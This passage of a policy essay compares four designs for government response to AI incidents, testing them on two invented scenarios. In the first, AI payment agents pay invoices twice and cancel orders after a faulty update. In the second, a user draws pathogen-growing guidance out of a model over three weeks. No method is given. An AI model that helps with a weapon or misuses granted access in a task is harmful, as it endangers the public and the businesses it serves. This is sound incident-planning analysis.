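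The cyber definition still leaves out many AI incidents. Brennen (2026) reports that 95 per cent of the 169 incidents in In-Q-Tel's 2021 study involved no attacker. The sample covers only incidents reported in the media between 1988 and 2021, so it provides little evidence about today's agents. But in nearly all of those cases, looking for an attacker would have been the wrong first step in a response plan.

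Legal powers are another problem, because cyber law typically covers only regulated operators, which often excludes AI developers. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* cites a September 2025 report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which concluded that the UK government lacked the powers it needed to intervene in an AI crisis. In the United States, the think tank CNAS (2025) found that the White House's AI Action Plan left questions about authorities open. These gaps are serious, but taking AI incidents out of the cyber plan would not fill them. A legislature has to create the missing powers, and it could give them to a cyber agency as easily as to any other body.

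The worry that harms outside security would get little attention is harder to answer. Horton (2026), in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*, reports that researchers at the Alan Turing Institute warn that people increasingly use AI to spread disinformation and incite violence after terror attacks and similar events, and want a crisis strategy specific to AI. Such a campaign doesn't require breaking into a computer. If a ransomware gang shut down a hospital in the same week, a cyber agency would reasonably deal with the hospital first.

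Requiring companies to report more kinds of harm would help only if someone were ready to act on them. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI emergencies, also distinguishes reporting from response.

### Four ways to organise it

Governments could handle AI incidents under the existing cyber plan, either unchanged or with an added annex on AI. They could also name AI as a hazard in an all-hazards framework, or write a separate AI plan with its own organisation.

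*AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) comes closest to proposing a separate plan. Developers would have to make a "national security case" before deploying an advanced model and report any incidents to a government agency, which would then be involved in changing their safety and security procedures. The paper tests the idea on an AI cyber incident, a slightly awkward choice because the cyber agency would want to be involved anyway.

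| Design | How it works | Who favours something like it |
|---|---|---|
| Full inclusion | The cyber agency leads on every AI incident under its existing plan | Nobody discussed here, though Grundy and Sadler fear Australia could end up with it |
| Cyber plan with an AI annex | The cyber agency still leads. The annex tells it which AI specialists to call and how to restrict a model | Hengesbaugh, for companies, and the AI Action Plan, for US federal agencies |
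| AI as a named hazard | A central crisis unit coordinates, and AI has its own lead body and detailed plan, like other hazards | Grundy and Sadler |
| Separate AI plan | A new organisation has its own duty desk, leader and reporting line | *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* |

*The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* supports an AI playbook that borrows tools from existing crisis frameworks. Such a playbook would fit either of the middle designs.

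Britain already has an all-hazards system of this kind, described in the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). Each serious risk belongs to the department that deals with the subject day to day, and a central unit, the COBR Directorate, supports the response. Over the past year, the government used these cross-government structures for storms, terror attacks and a meningitis outbreak, so officials get regular practice in using them. Biological security also has its own detailed strategy alongside the general plan, and AI could too.

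A hypothetical country of eight million people can illustrate how the designs differ. Its cyber agency has two officers on duty day and night, and can order cloud providers and other regulated companies to isolate a compromised system. The country also has a small AI institute, whose staff normally go home at six. Under the annex, the institute keeps one specialist on call. Under the last two designs, the institute leads on AI incidents and can order a developer to restrict a model.

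### Payments that nobody ordered

A cloud provider in this country rents out AI agents that pay bills and write to suppliers for 600 small businesses. At 17:00 one Friday, it installs an update from the model's developer, which is based abroad. By 22:00 the agents are paying invoices twice, putting down deposits on goods nobody wants and writing to strangers to cancel orders. They are using access the provider gave them. A bank's fraud desk notices the payments, assumes somebody has hacked the provider and calls the cyber agency at 22:50.

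Under full inclusion, the response starts well because the officers tell the provider to disconnect the agents, and the payments stop at 23:30. The agency may not have the power to order this, because nobody has compromised a system, but the officers don't yet know there was no compromise and the provider is glad to comply. A forensic team then searches for an intruder until Saturday afternoon, and nobody considers the update. A second provider installed it too, and its agents start doing the same thing on Saturday morning.

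The annex prevents most of that delay. Under it, the officers must call the AI institute whenever agents are involved, so a specialist reads the agents' transcripts while the forensic team looks for an intruder. By 02:00 the specialist has traced the change in behaviour to the update. The developer withdraws the update an hour later, before the second provider's agents do any harm.

If AI is a named hazard, the framework should specify that whoever takes the first call leads until the cause is clear. The cyber agency then runs the first few hours, and the institute takes over at 02:00. Without that rule, officials could spend the first hour arguing over whether the incident is a cyber or an AI one. The crisis unit can also bring in the financial regulator overnight to help the banks recover the payments, a step a cyber officer might not think of until morning.

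A separate AI plan does worse, even with the same specialists, because the bank thinks the incident is a hack and doesn't call them. The cyber officers contact the institute only at 04:00, when they are running out of places to look for an intruder.

| Design | Who leads | Who gets a call overnight | Power available | Main delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full inclusion | Cyber agency | The provider, a forensic firm and the banks | An order to isolate the agents, which may not be valid | Most of a day spent looking for an intruder |
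| AI annex | Cyber agency | The same, plus the AI institute and the developer | The same | Reaching the developer at night |
| Named hazard | Cyber agency, then the AI institute | The same, plus the financial regulator | The same, plus an order to the developer if it refuses to act | The handover, or an argument over the type of incident |
| Separate AI plan | Cyber agency, then the AI institute | The AI institute, but only at 04:00 | As for a named hazard | Five hours before the right specialists hear about it |

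An order to a foreign developer might be hard to enforce, and Britain could face this problem under its planned rules. Enforcement hardly matters in this case, because the developer wants to fix the fault.

### Effective help with a weapon

Staff at the same foreign developer review a conversation that their software has flagged. Over three weeks, a user in the imagined country has got the model to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen. The developer's biologists think the method would work. The developer blocks the account, but it knows only the user's name, which may be false, and payment card details. It wants to warn the country's government.

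Under full inclusion, the cyber agency is the only contact point for AI incidents, so the developer calls it. The duty officer asks which system is affected, and the developer says that none is. A sensible officer would call the police at once. But an officer who followed the plan closely might give the report the lowest severity rating and email it to the police, who might not read it until Wednesday. In the meantime, nobody would be looking for the user, who already has the method.

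An annex helps the officer only if it covers models that are working normally as well as attacks on AI systems. Such an annex would give the officer direct phone numbers for the counter-terrorism police and the health agency, and both could be at work within minutes. But the cyber agency would still formally be in charge of a manhunt and a possible outbreak. It has neither the skills nor the powers for these, so it should hand over control immediately.

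The all-hazards framework suits this case best, provided the danger to people determines which agency leads. The framework then treats the incident as a biological threat that happens to involve AI. The police lead the search, using a court order to trace the card, and the health agency warns laboratories and hospitals. The AI institute works with the developer to preserve the conversation and check whether other users have asked for the same thing. The framework loses much of this advantage if it puts every incident involving AI under the AI institute.

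| Design | Who leads | Who gets a call | Power used | Main delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full inclusion | Cyber agency, until it passes the case on | The police, perhaps by email | A police search or court order, once the police act | Up to a day, because the report mentions no breach |
| AI annex | Cyber agency, which should hand over at once | Police, health agency and AI institute, if the annex is broad enough | Police powers | The handover |
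| Named hazard | Police, with the health agency | The AI institute and the developer in support | Police and public health powers, plus an order to restrict the model if necessary | Perhaps an argument over whether the hazard is AI or biological |
| Separate AI plan | AI institute | The developer first, then the police and the health agency | An order to restrict the model, then police powers | Joining the AI plan to the existing plan for biological attacks |

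A separate AI plan works better here than it did on Friday night, because the first call goes to people who understand this kind of incident. The institute can quickly judge how serious the conversation is and get the gap in the safeguards closed. But its staff may concentrate on the model, which they know how to fix, when the urgent job is to find the user.

None of the four designs would help much in Wasil and colleagues' version of this threat, in which the user runs a model whose weights are public, because no developer would see the conversation and report it. The first sign might be a suspicious order at a laboratory supplier or someone becoming ill. For this scenario, their paper concentrates on prevention, including restrictions on releasing the weights of dangerous models.

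### Which arguments survive

The argument about the early hours is a good reason for the cyber agency to take the first call when something goes wrong with computers, but it doesn't justify keeping the agency in charge once the danger is clearly elsewhere. The staffing argument has the same limit, since one desk can take calls for several lead agencies.

A separate AI plan would create two chains of command, which is a strong argument against it. In the payments case, the country had the right specialists but lost five hours because they belonged to a different organisation from the one the bank called. An all-hazards framework avoids this delay if it has clear rules for handing incidents over.

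Grundy and Sadler's point about leadership also holds, mainly because of cases like the pathogen. Their objection to the cyber playbook is weaker, because an annex could supply most of what the playbook lacks. In the payments case, the annex did almost as well as the named hazard, and a government could probably write one in a few months without new legislation. An annex would be a sensible first step for any country that has not yet decided who should lead on AI.

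On balance, naming AI as a hazard is the best of the four designs, and it should include the annex. The cyber agency would take most first calls and lead while a cyberattack remained a serious possibility. After that, whichever body normally handles the danger to people would lead, and an AI body would lead only if the main task was to stop or correct an AI system. The framework should also require the cyber agency to bring in AI specialists after a set time, perhaps two hours, even if it still suspects an intruder.

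None of the four designs resolves the worry about neglected harms, because nobody is likely to declare a crisis over an ongoing problem such as a chatbot's slow effect on its users' mental health. Health and consumer regulators would have to watch for such harms in their ordinary work.
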